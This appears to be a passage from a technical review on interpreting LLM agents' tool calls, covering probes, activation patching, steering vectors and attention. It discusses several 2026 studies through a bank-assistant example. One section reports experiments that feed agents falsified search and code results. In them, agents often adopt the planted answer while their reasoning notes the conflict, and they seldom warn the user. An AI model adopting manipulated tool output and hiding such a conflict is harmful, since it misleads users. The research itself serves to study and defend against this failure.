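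Another test is to predict one model's errors from a different model's hidden states. If these work as well as the first model's own states, the probe doesn't need information that only the first model has. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three models of similar size in *Masked by Consensus*. Over whole test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that models predicted their own correctness no better than another model did.

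Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models obscured a difference between probing a model's own states and probing another model's. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs of one model's success usually predicted the other's too. They kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's own states had a small but consistent advantage on factual questions, closing about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score, but no advantage on mathematical ones. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact.

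A model's hidden states therefore do seem to contain some information about what it can recall, but much of what a probe detects is available to any model that reads the same question. This fits the stronger results on arithmetic, where the difficulty is in the text. Whether the probe detects recall or difficulty may not matter for deciding when to allow a tool call, but it matters for explaining one, because "the model could not recall this" and "this looks like a hard question" are different reasons.

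Even the part of the signal found only inside the model may reflect confidence rather than correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases in which a model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained to recognise correct answers often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. An agent that relied on such a probe to decide when to call a tool would skip the call when the model was confidently wrong, which is when it most needs one.

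Sadeghi and Becker found a related limit when they steered models towards "unknown". Steering raised the rate at which the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points in cases where they had been wrong and inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeatedly given the same wrong answer.

Hidden states are a better guide to whether a model needs help than to whether a particular tool will help. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on hidden states to predict both. The networks predicted need more accurately than the models' own reports did, but they did not reliably predict whether the tool would help. When GPT-OSS-120B could already describe a person or thing accurately, forcing it to search the web before answering made 32% of its answers less accurate.

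### When the result conflicts with what the model knows

After calling a tool, an agent has to decide how far to trust the result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering what tools returned to 14 models. In the web search test, the models answered 418 factual questions with search results that another model had rewritten to support a wrong answer. For a question about Germany's chancellor, for instance, the results named Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.

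The agents gave the planted answer in 68.0% of the cases where they saw it. Some of this is reasonable, because people give agents search tools to find newer information than the model has. But the agents also adopted the planted answer 56.4% of the time on questions that the model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, for example, but several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading altered results. Four more powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted planted answers about half the time on a smaller set of questions.

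Plausibility made a large difference. Adoption fell to 12.6% when the planted answer came from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor. The test is also harsh, because the rewriting removed the right answer from the results and a further search returned altered results too.

Calculations give a cleaner test because the right answer never changes. When researchers altered a code tool's output by up to a factor of two, sometimes also reversing its sign, the agents adopted the wrong number in 35.5% of cases. In a comparison with six models, the rate was 40.2% when the number came from a tool call and 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. This comparison suggests that an agent's treatment of a result depends on more than the result itself, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the source because the two conditions also differed in whether the model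 had access to a tool.

The agents often wrote about the conflict before adopting the wrong answer. When Qwen3-235B adopted a wrong number from the code tool, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96.0% of cases and included the correct value in 64.2%. But across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained planted content included a warning to the user, so reading the answer alone would rarely reveal the conflict.

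In three open-weight models, a probe on the hidden states after the code tool's first result distinguished correct outputs from altered ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

Yang and colleagues then tried steering the models with the average difference between the hidden states for altered and correct outputs. This generally made the models adopt fewer wrong numbers, but only Qwen3-30B became clearly more accurate. At the strongest setting, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool was right. Telling agents to check conflicting results with further calls was safer but had a modest effect, reducing adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for web search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code tool, with almost no loss of accuracy when the results were correct.

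## What inside the model turns a request into a tool call?

Researchers also change a model's hidden states and see whether its output changes, because probes cannot show what produces a tool call. In an October 2026 paper, Gong and colleagues give the fullest account from such experiments, tracing the choice between calling a tool and replying in text from one word of the request to the first token of the reply.

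### Copying and adding internal states

Activation patching starts with two similar prompts that lead to different outputs. *PatchLens* (2026) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the copied state was enough to change the answer. Repeating the swap at other layers and positions maps where the model holds information about the city.

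*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a state from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the state is sufficient to produce it, while copying the other way tests whether the original state was necessary. The results can differ when either of two components can trigger a tool call alone, because restoring one produces a call but disabling one changes nothing. Patching also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Both landmark prompts are in English, so swapping states between them can't show how the model recognises the language.

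Steering adds a direction to a hidden state instead of replacing the whole state:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v as the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of prompts. Patching copies the whole saved state, including details specific to one prompt, while steering tests whether the same direction works for every prompt.

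### One verb, two outcomes

An agent's prompt can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, any of which might affect the choice. Gong and colleagues simplified the problem by using coding tasks in which changing one verb changes what the model does. In one example, the model has a single tool, `write_file`, and the request begins "Save the function body in solve.py". Qwen3-8B starts a tool call in response, but it replies in text when "Save" is replaced with "Explore" and the rest of the prompt is unchanged.

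The verbs that led to calls were "add", "build", "complete", "save" and "write". Those that led to text were "discuss", "explore", "inspect", "review" and "study". The researchers assembled 500 pairs, used 300 to look for the mechanism and kept 200 to test it.

They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the model's choice. This makes the experiment cleaner, but the near-perfect results below come from requests selected for clear-cut behaviour, so they don't show how often the verb determines the choice in ordinary use.

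The effect of a verb also depends on the tool. With `write_file` available, requests to "review" led to a call 4% of the time. When the researchers offered a tool named `submit_review` instead, that rate rose to 100%, and the rate for "write" fell from 100% to 34%. So the model acts on a verb when the available tool can do what the verb describes, rather than responding to a fixed list of action words.

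### The tool-call vector

The researchers copied hidden states from "write" runs into the matching "discuss" runs, one layer at a time. The copy had its effect at the verb's position in early layers and at the last position of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, replacing the state at that position produced a tool call for every held-out analysis request.

The result is informative because the swap at the last position already works with a third of the layers still to come. In the final layer, it would have to work, because the model computes the next token directly from that layer's state at the last position.

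To find out what the successful patches had in common, the researchers subtracted the layer-24 state for the analysis request from the state for the execution request in each of the 300 pairs. They averaged the differences and called the result the tool-call vector. Adding it to the hidden states for held-out analysis requests made the model open a call every time, and subtracting it from the states for execution requests stopped every call.

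They also measured how far each change moved the raw score that the model gives the reserved token, before it converts scores into probabilities:

sufficiency = (score after adding − analysis score) ÷ (execution score − analysis score)

necessity = (execution score − score after removing) ÷ (execution score − analysis score)

The average score was 32.28 on execution requests and 25.11 on analysis requests, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector to analysis requests raised their average to 32.50, an increase of 7.39, or 1.03 times the gap (the sufficiency). Removing it from execution requests lowered their average to 24.80, a drop of 1.04 times the gap (the necessity). Both changes slightly overshot the gap.

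The steering vector's length alone explains little of this effect. In a separate check at layer 24, random vectors of the same length produced calls on 18.7% of analysis requests and stopped about 2% of calls on execution requests. Closely matched pairs probably also helped, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the differences between example states point in a consistent direction.

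### Calling as the default

The vector is a difference between two kinds of request, so it cannot show whether "write" pushes the model towards a call or "discuss" pushes it away. To find out, Gong and colleagues tried neutral verbs, such as "handle" and "process", and found an average call probability of 0.85, compared with 0.004 for analysis verbs. Calling was therefore close to the default, and the analysis verbs suppressed it.

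They then removed parts of the scaffold to find what caused this default. The format template tells the model how to write a tool call, including the reserved token that opens it.

| Parts of the scaffold present | Call probability, neutral request | Call probability, analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description, format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions, format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
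| Role instructions, filler as long as the tool description, format template | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions, tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

With only the format template, the model was almost certain to open a tool call, even though the prompt listed no tools. Adding the tool description made the model more sensitive to the wording of the request. Neutral filler of the same length had some of this effect, so the description's content explains only part of it.

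The last row is ambiguous because the experiment counts a call only if the reply starts with the reserved token, and the instruction to use that token is in the template. Without the template, the model may have lost the tendency to call a tool, or it may only have lost the instruction on how to begin the call.

The default also requires a task. With the full scaffold in place, empty messages, greetings and unrelated questions never led to a call, but a task description with no verb did 32.3% of the time.

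### Features that hold the call back

Most of the difference along the tool-call vector builds up in layers 20 to 23. Feed-forward blocks supply 78% of it and attention the rest. Gong and colleagues used transcoders to see what the feed-forward blocks contribute.

A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate a feed-forward block using a small number of active features at a time. It receives the same input as the block and approximates the output as a sum:

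output ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Each aᵢ is the zero or positive activation of one feature, each wᵢ is the direction that feature adds to the hidden state, and b is a constant. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), training penalises both imitation errors and total activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. A transcoder imitates the step from a block's input to its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state.

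The transcoders for the four layers have 655,360 features between them. The researchers scored each one by its contribution to the gap between the two kinds of request:

contribution = (average activation on execution requests − average activation on analysis requests) × (how far its direction points along the tool-call vector)

Suppose a feature's average activation is 0.5 on execution requests and 2 on analysis requests, and its direction points away from calling, with a value of −0.4. Its contribution is (0.5 − 2) × (−0.4), or 0.6. The feature widens the gap by suppressing calls on analysis requests.

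In absolute value, features more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much as those more active on execution requests. Most of this came from layer 23. One feature in that layer was most active on requests with "discuss" and "explore", and its direction favoured words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

To test for a causal effect, the researchers took the five features that suppressed calls most and set their contributions to zero, leaving the analysis requests unchanged. The share of requests that led to a call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they instead zeroed randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers, the share was 2.5%. This is good evidence that the five features suppress calls, but they are a small part of the mechanism. Zeroing them closed only 8.8% of the gap along the tool-call vector, and about three-quarters of the requests still got a text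 reply.

Another experiment swapped the outputs of all four feed-forward blocks between paired runs, which moved each hidden state about three-quarters of the way along the vector towards its partner's. Analysis requests then led to tool calls 95% of the time, as expected. But execution requests still led to calls 93% of the time, although their states had moved just as far in the opposite direction. So the model usually called a tool from intermediate states too, which fits the idea that calling is the default.

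After layer 24, other components turn the state into the opening token. Three attention heads (separate units within the attention step) attend more to the format template on execution requests. Adding the tool-call vector on analysis requests restores most of these heads' support for a call. Setting one transcoder feature in layer 34 to its activation on the matching execution request raised the tool-call rate on analysis requests to 37%.

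We can be less confident in the individual features than in the vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that the features that reappear after retraining mostly match single neurons of the original model. The other features varied more between training runs. A different transcoder might therefore split the same suppression among different features.

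### Longer runs and other models

Gong and colleagues tested the vector on web searches, database queries and emails, after adjusting its length for each kind of task. It started and stopped calls in every held-out case. They also tried requests that contain no command, such as questions beginning "Is it true that", and removing the vector stopped 93.1% of the calls Qwen3-8B made in response.

The vector worked less well in realistic runs. The researchers used recorded conversations from τ²-Bench, a test of agents that serve simulated customers. These prompts had about 5,400 to 15,700 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. Removing the vector stopped only 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, while adding it produced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors changed at most 1.5% of the choices. The vector clearly has an effect in such runs, but the model still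 made most of its calls without it, so something else must also support them.

The researchers repeated the procedure on six more models, with a separate vector for each:

| Model | Choices changed on new kinds of task | Calls stopped, requests without a command | Calls stopped, long runs | Calls produced, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.7% | 100% | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 93.1% | 36.7% | 70.0% |
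| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.1% | 100% | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 43.0% | 35.5% | 95.5% | 45.0% |

IBM's Granite had the weakest results on new kinds of task and on requests without a command, although removing its vector stopped nearly all its tool calls in long runs. For Qwen3.5-4B, adding the vector in long runs did almost nothing, even though the researchers derived it from conversations in the same benchmark. In all seven models, features more active on analysis requests contributed more to the gap, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3.

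Stronger steering can also disrupt calls regardless of its direction. At 1.5 times the normal strength, a random vector stopped 73.8% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls on requests without a command. For that model, a high success rate at this strength would therefore be weak evidence about the tool-call vector itself.

The main experiments on Qwen3-8B were run with its written reasoning switched off, but Esakkiraja and colleagues steered models that reason first. They computed the steering direction from hidden states before the reasoning began, then added it while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. At their strongest settings, this changed between 11% and 79% of choices. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer with reasoning switched on. On one benchmark, steering it towards a call changed 62% of its choices with reasoning and 29% without.

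### Is calling always the default?

Other experiments support a lean towards calling, but not in every model or with every prompt. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call: Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, compared calls with replies that ask the user for missing information. In six models, they identified internal features that accompany each choice and measured m, the average activation of the "call" features minus that of the "ask" features. They then fitted this formula:

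P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

All six models leaned towards calling a tool when the features for and against calling were balanced. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability of a call at that point was 89%. It would have been 50%, with β₀ equal to zero, if only the balance of features mattered. The lean was already detectable in Qwen3.5-4B before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so that training cannot be its only source. The point of balance depends on which features the researchers select and how they average them, but the lean remained in 34 of 36 variations of the method.

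By contrast, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found that the normal rate of calling ranged from 7% to 83% across five models when the prompt made tool use optional. The 7% rate came from a later version of Qwen3-4B. The tasks may explain much of the difference from Gong and colleagues' results, because a model can attempt a trivia question or a sum from memory but can't save a file by replying in text.

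*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, a "Lazy Agent" that often doesn't call a tool even when a probe can detect the need for one. A tool list and a call format therefore don't make every model prone to calling tools. A safer conclusion is that the scaffold sets a starting tendency, which differs by model and task, and the request then raises or lowers it.

### What successful steering leaves open

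A vector that controls a choice may not be the one the model normally uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to a hidden state don't affect the model's output. If v changes the output and u is a change that doesn't, then v + u has the same effect as v, at least for small changes. Many different vectors can therefore pass the same test. In their experiments on traits such as politeness, two methods of finding a vector gave very different directions with similar effects on the text. Some of those pairs may have matched because neither vector changed the text much, but the mathematical argument doesn't depend on why they matched.

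An intervention may also produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. Some interventions produced the expected answer through these pathways, and measuring how unusual the altered state looked did not reliably detect this. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, using a type of intervention designed to avoid the model's usual direction.

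Gong and colleagues support their case with steering and with three other kinds of experiment: copying real hidden states, removing parts of the scaffold and silencing features. The results all agree. But the direction summarizes a computation spread over many components. In Qwen3-8B, copying in the outputs of a core of 18 components reproduced nearly the whole difference, but random sets of the same size did almost as well.

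Steering can change a model's choice without making it correct. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered models that could call a tool, answer directly, ask for information or decline. In Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but of the 93 already correct decisions it was applied to, 52 became wrong.

### What the bank could learn

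If the bank's assistant runs on an open-weight model, its developer could derive a tool-call vector from the assistant's own prompts and remove it just before the web search about Norvane. If this stopped the call and removing a random vector of the same length did not, the developer would have evidence that the call depended on the same internal state as the assistant's other calls. With a closed model, the developer could still vary the request and the scaffold. For example, the assistant might call a tool when the employee asks it to "get our exposure to Norvane" but reply in text when asked to "discuss" that exposure.

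These tests could help explain why the assistant called a tool instead of asking which subsidiary the employee meant, but not why it chose the wrong tool. In a model like Qwen3-8B, calls to `web_search` and `query_positions` begin with the same reserved token, and Gong and colleagues did not study whether the model then picks a suitable tool. To explain that choice, the developer would have to compare the hidden states that lead to each tool, as Wu and colleagues do.

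## What decides which tool is called?

Wu and colleagues looked for a model's choice of tool in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The prompt listed the tools, gave the request and opened a tool call, ending at the quotation mark before the tool's name. The model's next words therefore showed which tool it had picked.

### One vector per tool

For each tool, the researchers started with two or three requests that clearly needed it, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for `get_weather`. They ran the model on each request, saved the hidden state at the last token and averaged the states for each tool. They called this average the tool vector. To identify which tool a new request needed, they compared its hidden state with every tool vector and chose the tool whose vector had the highest cosine similarity.

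The difference between two tool vectors gives a direction for steering:

h′ = h + α(v₂ − v₁)

Here h is the hidden state, v₁ is the vector of the tool the request needs, v₂ is the vector of the tool the researchers want instead, and α, usually 0.7, sets the strength of the change. The researchers change the hidden state once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model writes the rest normally.

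Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the bank assistant's tool vectors were (4, 1) for `web_search` and (1, 4) for `query_positions`. A request with the state (3, 2) has a cosine of 0.94 with the first and 0.74 with the second, so the method classifies it as a web search. Steering towards the database adds 0.7 × (−3, 3), which gives (0.9, 4.1). The cosine is now 0.44 with `web_search` and almost 1 with `query_positions`.

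The main test used 15 simple tools, which make 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. The test requests had not contributed to the tool vectors. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering made the model name the target in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. In the three models studied most closely, random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs. Testing on a different request for each tool changed the steering rates by up to 19 percentage points.

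Many of the failures happen because some tool names start with the same token. Steering at the last layer affects only the first token the model writes, and four of the 15 names begin with `get`. If a weather request is steered towards `get_news`, the model still writes `get` and then completes it as `get_weather`. Renaming the tools so that each name began with a different token raised Gemma 3 4B's success rate from 56% to 89%.

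After a switch, the model often wrote arguments that suited the new tool. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B from the stock-price tool to search, it turned a question about Apple's share price into a search for "Apple stock price". When they steered it from the alarm to the stock-price tool, it responded to "Set alarm for 7am" by looking up Apple's shares, although the request didn't mention Apple. The models adapted the arguments in much the same way when the researchers wrote the target tool's name into the prompt instead. A well-formed call is therefore weak evidence that the model had a good reason to pick that tool.

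### More than raising a name's score

Steering could work without revealing anything about how a model chooses. After the last layer, the model scores each next token by how far the hidden state points in that token's direction. Adding a vector that points towards the token `search` to the hidden state would make the model write `search`, whatever happened in the earlier layers.

To test this, Wu and colleagues built a second direction from the output weights that score the two tools' names. They added it at the same strength as the steering direction, one layer at a time. They also tested the steering direction after removing the part that it shares with this name direction. The table gives the number of pairs switched, out of 210, when every tool name starts with a different token:

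| Model and layer | Steering direction | Name direction | Steering direction without the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, middle | 108 | 37 | 101 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last | 187 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, middle | 123 | 69 | 103 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last | 188 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 63 | 9 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 165 | 210 | 1 |

At the last layer, steering works by raising the score of the target's name, and the name direction does this better than the steering direction. In the middle layers, the steering direction switches more pairs and works almost as well without the shared part. It must therefore change something that later layers use to produce a name, so the model makes part of the choice before the last layer. The researchers picked the middle layers where the steering direction's advantage was largest, which could have exaggerated it, but the steering direction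 also did better at those layers on other requests.

They also checked whether the model's own states differ along this direction. For two requests that need different tools, they copied the difference between the model's hidden states into one of the runs. At the layers where this had a substantial effect, copying only the part along the steering direction produced 30% to 84% of that effect. The remainder also had an effect, so the direction captures only some of what the model uses.

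### Topic or tool

Wu and colleagues tested whether the hidden states reflected only the topic of a request by comparing them with a small text encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The encoder saw only the request, not the tool list. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public set of tests for tool calls, the encoder identified the right tool 81% of the time. The hidden states of three models trained as assistants identified it 53% to 74% of the time, although those models wrote the correct name at least 90% of the time.

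Being able to read the right tool from a model's hidden states may reveal little about whether the model will name that tool. Before Gemma 3 4B was trained as an assistant, the right tool could be read from its hidden states in 75% of cases, but the model wrote the right name in only 3%.

Some evidence suggests that the hidden states contain more than the topic. The researchers deleted the needed tool from the list, kept the request the same and recorded which tool the model picked instead. They then tried to predict the replacement from the hidden state before the deletion and, separately, from the state after it. In 21 cases only one of the two predictions was right, and in 18 of those the correct prediction came from the state after the deletion. An encoder that never sees the tool list could not show this difference. Steering also worked among the tools of a simulated airline, which all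 share a topic, in 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen 3 4B.

Steering fails for some tools with nearly the same meaning. In three models, it never switched a call from `send_email` to `send_message`. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to tool vectors that are almost parallel, which leaves little difference to steer with. The names may also contribute, since both start with "send". The vectors for `search_web` and `lookup_online` were even closer to parallel, but those names start differently, and steering switched between them in half of the trials.

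On ten similar tools from another benchmark, MetaTool, steering switched 64% to 68% of calls. It switched 47% to 57% for the most similar third of tool pairs and 67% to 84% for the least similar third.

Steering was less accurate with real services. The researchers used 15 from ToolBench, three in each of five domains, such as finance. In the three models studied most closely, steering moved the call to the right domain in 25 to 30 of 30 pairs, but to the right service in only 8 to 12. A direction built from the average of each domain succeeded and failed on the same pairs, so the vectors' information about individual services added nothing. Steering between two services in the same domain never worked. The service names in each domain also share their first token, so steering at the last layer could not have separated them even if the hidden states did.

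### Two similar data sources

These limits matter for the bank employee who wants to know why the assistant picked one source of company information over another. The names `web_search` and `query_positions` start differently, so steering could probably switch between them. Interpreting the vectors would be harder. If the developer built one from requests for news and the other from requests for holdings, a request about "exposure" might be closer to the news vector just because of its wording. This comparison would show which examples the request resembles, but not why the assistant searched the web.

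The developer could write pairs of example requests about the same companies, differing only in whether the answer is in the bank's records. If the hidden states then identified the right source better than a text encoder did, they would contain information about the choice beyond the request's topic. Two internal databases called `query_positions` and `query_limits` would also need temporary names with different first tokens. If the method still couldn't separate them, that would be a limit of the method, since the model might still have a consistent basis for choosing one.

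### Attention to the right tool

An agent might also pick the wrong tool because the model paid too little attention to the right one. Each attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token.

In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) measured how much attention each tool's definition received just before the model named a tool. Chen gave three models 300 BFCL tasks each and found 198 wrong choices. In 80% of these, the correct tool had received the most attention, compared with the 21% expected by chance. The wrongly chosen tool had received more attention than the correct one in only 10%.

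Chen then tried to repair the failures. Some repairs changed the prompt, while others changed the model's computation:

| Change | Failures repaired | Correct choices broken |
|---|---|---|
| List the correct tool first | 18.2% | 5.1% |
| List the correct tool twice | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Raise the score of the correct tool's name | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Increase attention to the correct tool | 90.9% | 2.7% |
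| Steer the hidden state towards the correct tool | 90.9% | 1.9% |

Chen reports that prompt repairs recovered at most 23%, and concludes that the failures arise in the readout, the late stage where the model converts its internal state into a tool name. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The three changes to the computation all push the model towards an answer the experimenter already knows, so they could correct a mistake wherever it began. The prompt repairs only moved or repeated the correct tool's definition. If the bank's assistant searches the web because the description of `query_positions` doesn't mention exposure, neither edit would add the missing word.

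Chen also points out that the attention change and the steering repaired mostly the same failures, but this is weak evidence that the two methods are related. The number of failures that both repaired, divided by the number that at least one repaired, was 0.87. For two unrelated methods that each repair 91% of failures, that ratio would be about 0.83.

The failures are somewhat artificial because Chen's test counted as each model's choice the tool name to which it gave the highest probability, rather than letting it write the call freely. The models were right 78% of the time by that measure, but they named the right function about 93% of the time when they wrote calls freely. Many of the 198 failures might therefore not have happened in normal use.

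### What attention can and cannot show

Researchers have debated whether attention weights explain a model's output since at least Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. The weights show where a head takes information from, but not what that information is or how later layers use it. A model could attend strongly to the description of `query_positions` because it is about to call that tool or because the description gives it a reason not to.

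Changing the attention gives better evidence than measuring it. As Chen moved attention to the correct tool from strongly reduced to strongly increased, the average probability of that tool rose from 0.18 to 0.90. Increasing attention to a wrong tool had the opposite effect. Attention can therefore affect the choice, although part of the effect is probably the model copying the tool's name from its definition. When Chen increased attention to everything in the definition except the name, this fixed 44% of failures but broke 39% of correct choices.

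This does not mean that a model's ordinary attention determines its choice. In most of the failures Chen reports, the model did not call the tool that received the most attention, so explaining its choice by the most-attended tool would have been wrong.

Attention can still help correct tool choices. Chen built a selector that, when the model's preference is weak, picks whichever of the three most likely tools gets the most attention. It raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9% without being told the right answer, but calls the models wrote freely were more accurate. In a simulated airline task with several steps, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. Choosing the right tool doesn't guarantee a correct call. A mild increase in attention to the correct tool repaired 67% of the wrong names in freely written calls, but the share of calls with both the right name and the right arguments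 fell from 63% to 59%.

### Warnings of wrong calls

Even if hidden states can't explain a choice, they may show which choices to check. Wu and colleagues measured the gap between a request's similarity to its closest tool vector and to the second closest. When the gap was small, the model was more likely to call the wrong tool. Across four models, the gap predicted wrong calls on BFCL with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. In three of them, it clearly beat a simple confidence measure based on the first token of each tool's name. Comparing the probabilities of the full names worked about as well but took much more computation.

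Holding back the 30% of calls with the smallest gaps would have caught 75% of Gemma 3 4B's errors but only 43% of Qwen 3 4B's. These figures are uncertain because the models made only 13 to 61 errors each.

Other methods check the call after the model has written it but before it runs. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a small network on last-layer states from the tool's name, its arguments and the closing bracket. It classified 86% of calls correctly for GPT-OSS-20B, 74% for a Qwen model and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating each request three times and checking whether the calls agreed was about 94% accurate. But because most calls are correct, a method can have high accuracy and still miss many of the wrong ones. For the Qwen model, repetition found only 45% of the wrong calls, while the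 network found 74%.

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* tested linear probes on a wider range of models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the finished call. Most had an AUROC above 0.80, and they worked best in the middle to late layers and on the largest models. Probes trained on some kinds of error also detected others, often with an AUROC above 0.75, which suggests they detect something more general than one kind of error.

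In practice the probes would raise many false alarms. A threshold that caught 90% of errors also flagged about 34% of correct calls in the 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion. If 100 of 1,000 calls were wrong, a probe on one of the larger models would catch 90 of them and also flag about 306 of the 900 correct calls.

Most errors in that study were arguments with the wrong value or type, and only 200 of the 750 test requests involved choosing among several tools. A probe trained on such data might not flag the bank's web search, because the call is well formed and its arguments match the employee's words. The bank would need examples of an agent using a valid tool that could not answer the question.

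Warnings can also be accurate even when the cause of the error is unclear. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to browse live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla, the agent tried to type into a search box that was not listed.

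A probe could predict these invented actions before the model wrote anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of them and broke 7% of valid actions, but a small change to how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. Strengthening groups of attention heads and weakening feed-forward blocks corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions.

The agent also relied on different information for different valid actions. When the researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the action list, the agent often still chose correctly if it had used the same page element before, because it could recover the element from its history. One step may therefore depend on the list and the next on the history, even when the two actions look alike.

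### Links between calls

In longer tasks, an agent may call a tool because an earlier call returned something it can use. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested whether a model's hidden states reflect these links. They recorded 105 runs of a shop's customer-service agent built on Qwen3-32B and counted a later call as dependent on an earlier one if its arguments contained text from the earlier call's result. For instance, if `get_user` returns the user number 123 and `get_order` then uses it, the second call depends on the first.

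A linear probe on the hidden states at the end of both calls detected these links with an AUROC of 0.869. Using the calls' positions in the run alone gave 0.792, and adding the tools' names and overlapping text raised this to 0.830. For indirect links, where one call affects another only through calls in between, the probe's AUROC was 0.986, though Sun and Kazakov warn that the comparison cases were easier. The hidden states added nothing beyond position on a benchmark where the model plans all its calls at once, because the order of the calls already shows most of the links.

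The probe seems to detect the structure of the links more than the values that pass along them. When the researchers replaced an identifier in a tool's result with another valid one, the probe found almost the same links. When they emptied a result, which forced the agent to change its plan, the links changed clearly. The first test was weak, however, because later calls would have used only 32 of the 120 replaced identifiers.

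Sun and Kazakov also copied hidden states between runs that differed in one link. This slightly shifted the probe's readings later in the run but never changed the agent's next call. They found the same with Llama-3.3-70B. The models therefore carry information about which calls depend on which, but nobody has shown that they use it to choose the next tool.

An auditor can already find such links in the record by matching text, as the researchers did. A probe would be more useful where the text doesn't match, for example if the bank's assistant added up several holdings and used the total in its next call. Sun and Kazakov did not test such cases.

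## Can a choice be explained in readable internal features?

Probes and tool vectors can identify a hidden state that leads to a web search, but only as a direction, an unlabeled list of thousands of numbers. If the bank's developer could break the state into parts with readable labels, such as "asks for internal records" or "recent news", the parts active just before the call might explain why the agent made it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce such parts. Newer methods train language models to describe hidden states in sentences.

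### Breaking a hidden state into features

An ordinary autoencoder compresses data. Its encoder turns the input into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that list. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also rebuilds its input, but that its list can be longer than the input. The SAE is instead limited by a requirement that almost every number on the list be zero at any one time.

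For a hidden state h, the calculation is:

aᵢ = φ(eᵢ · h + cᵢ)

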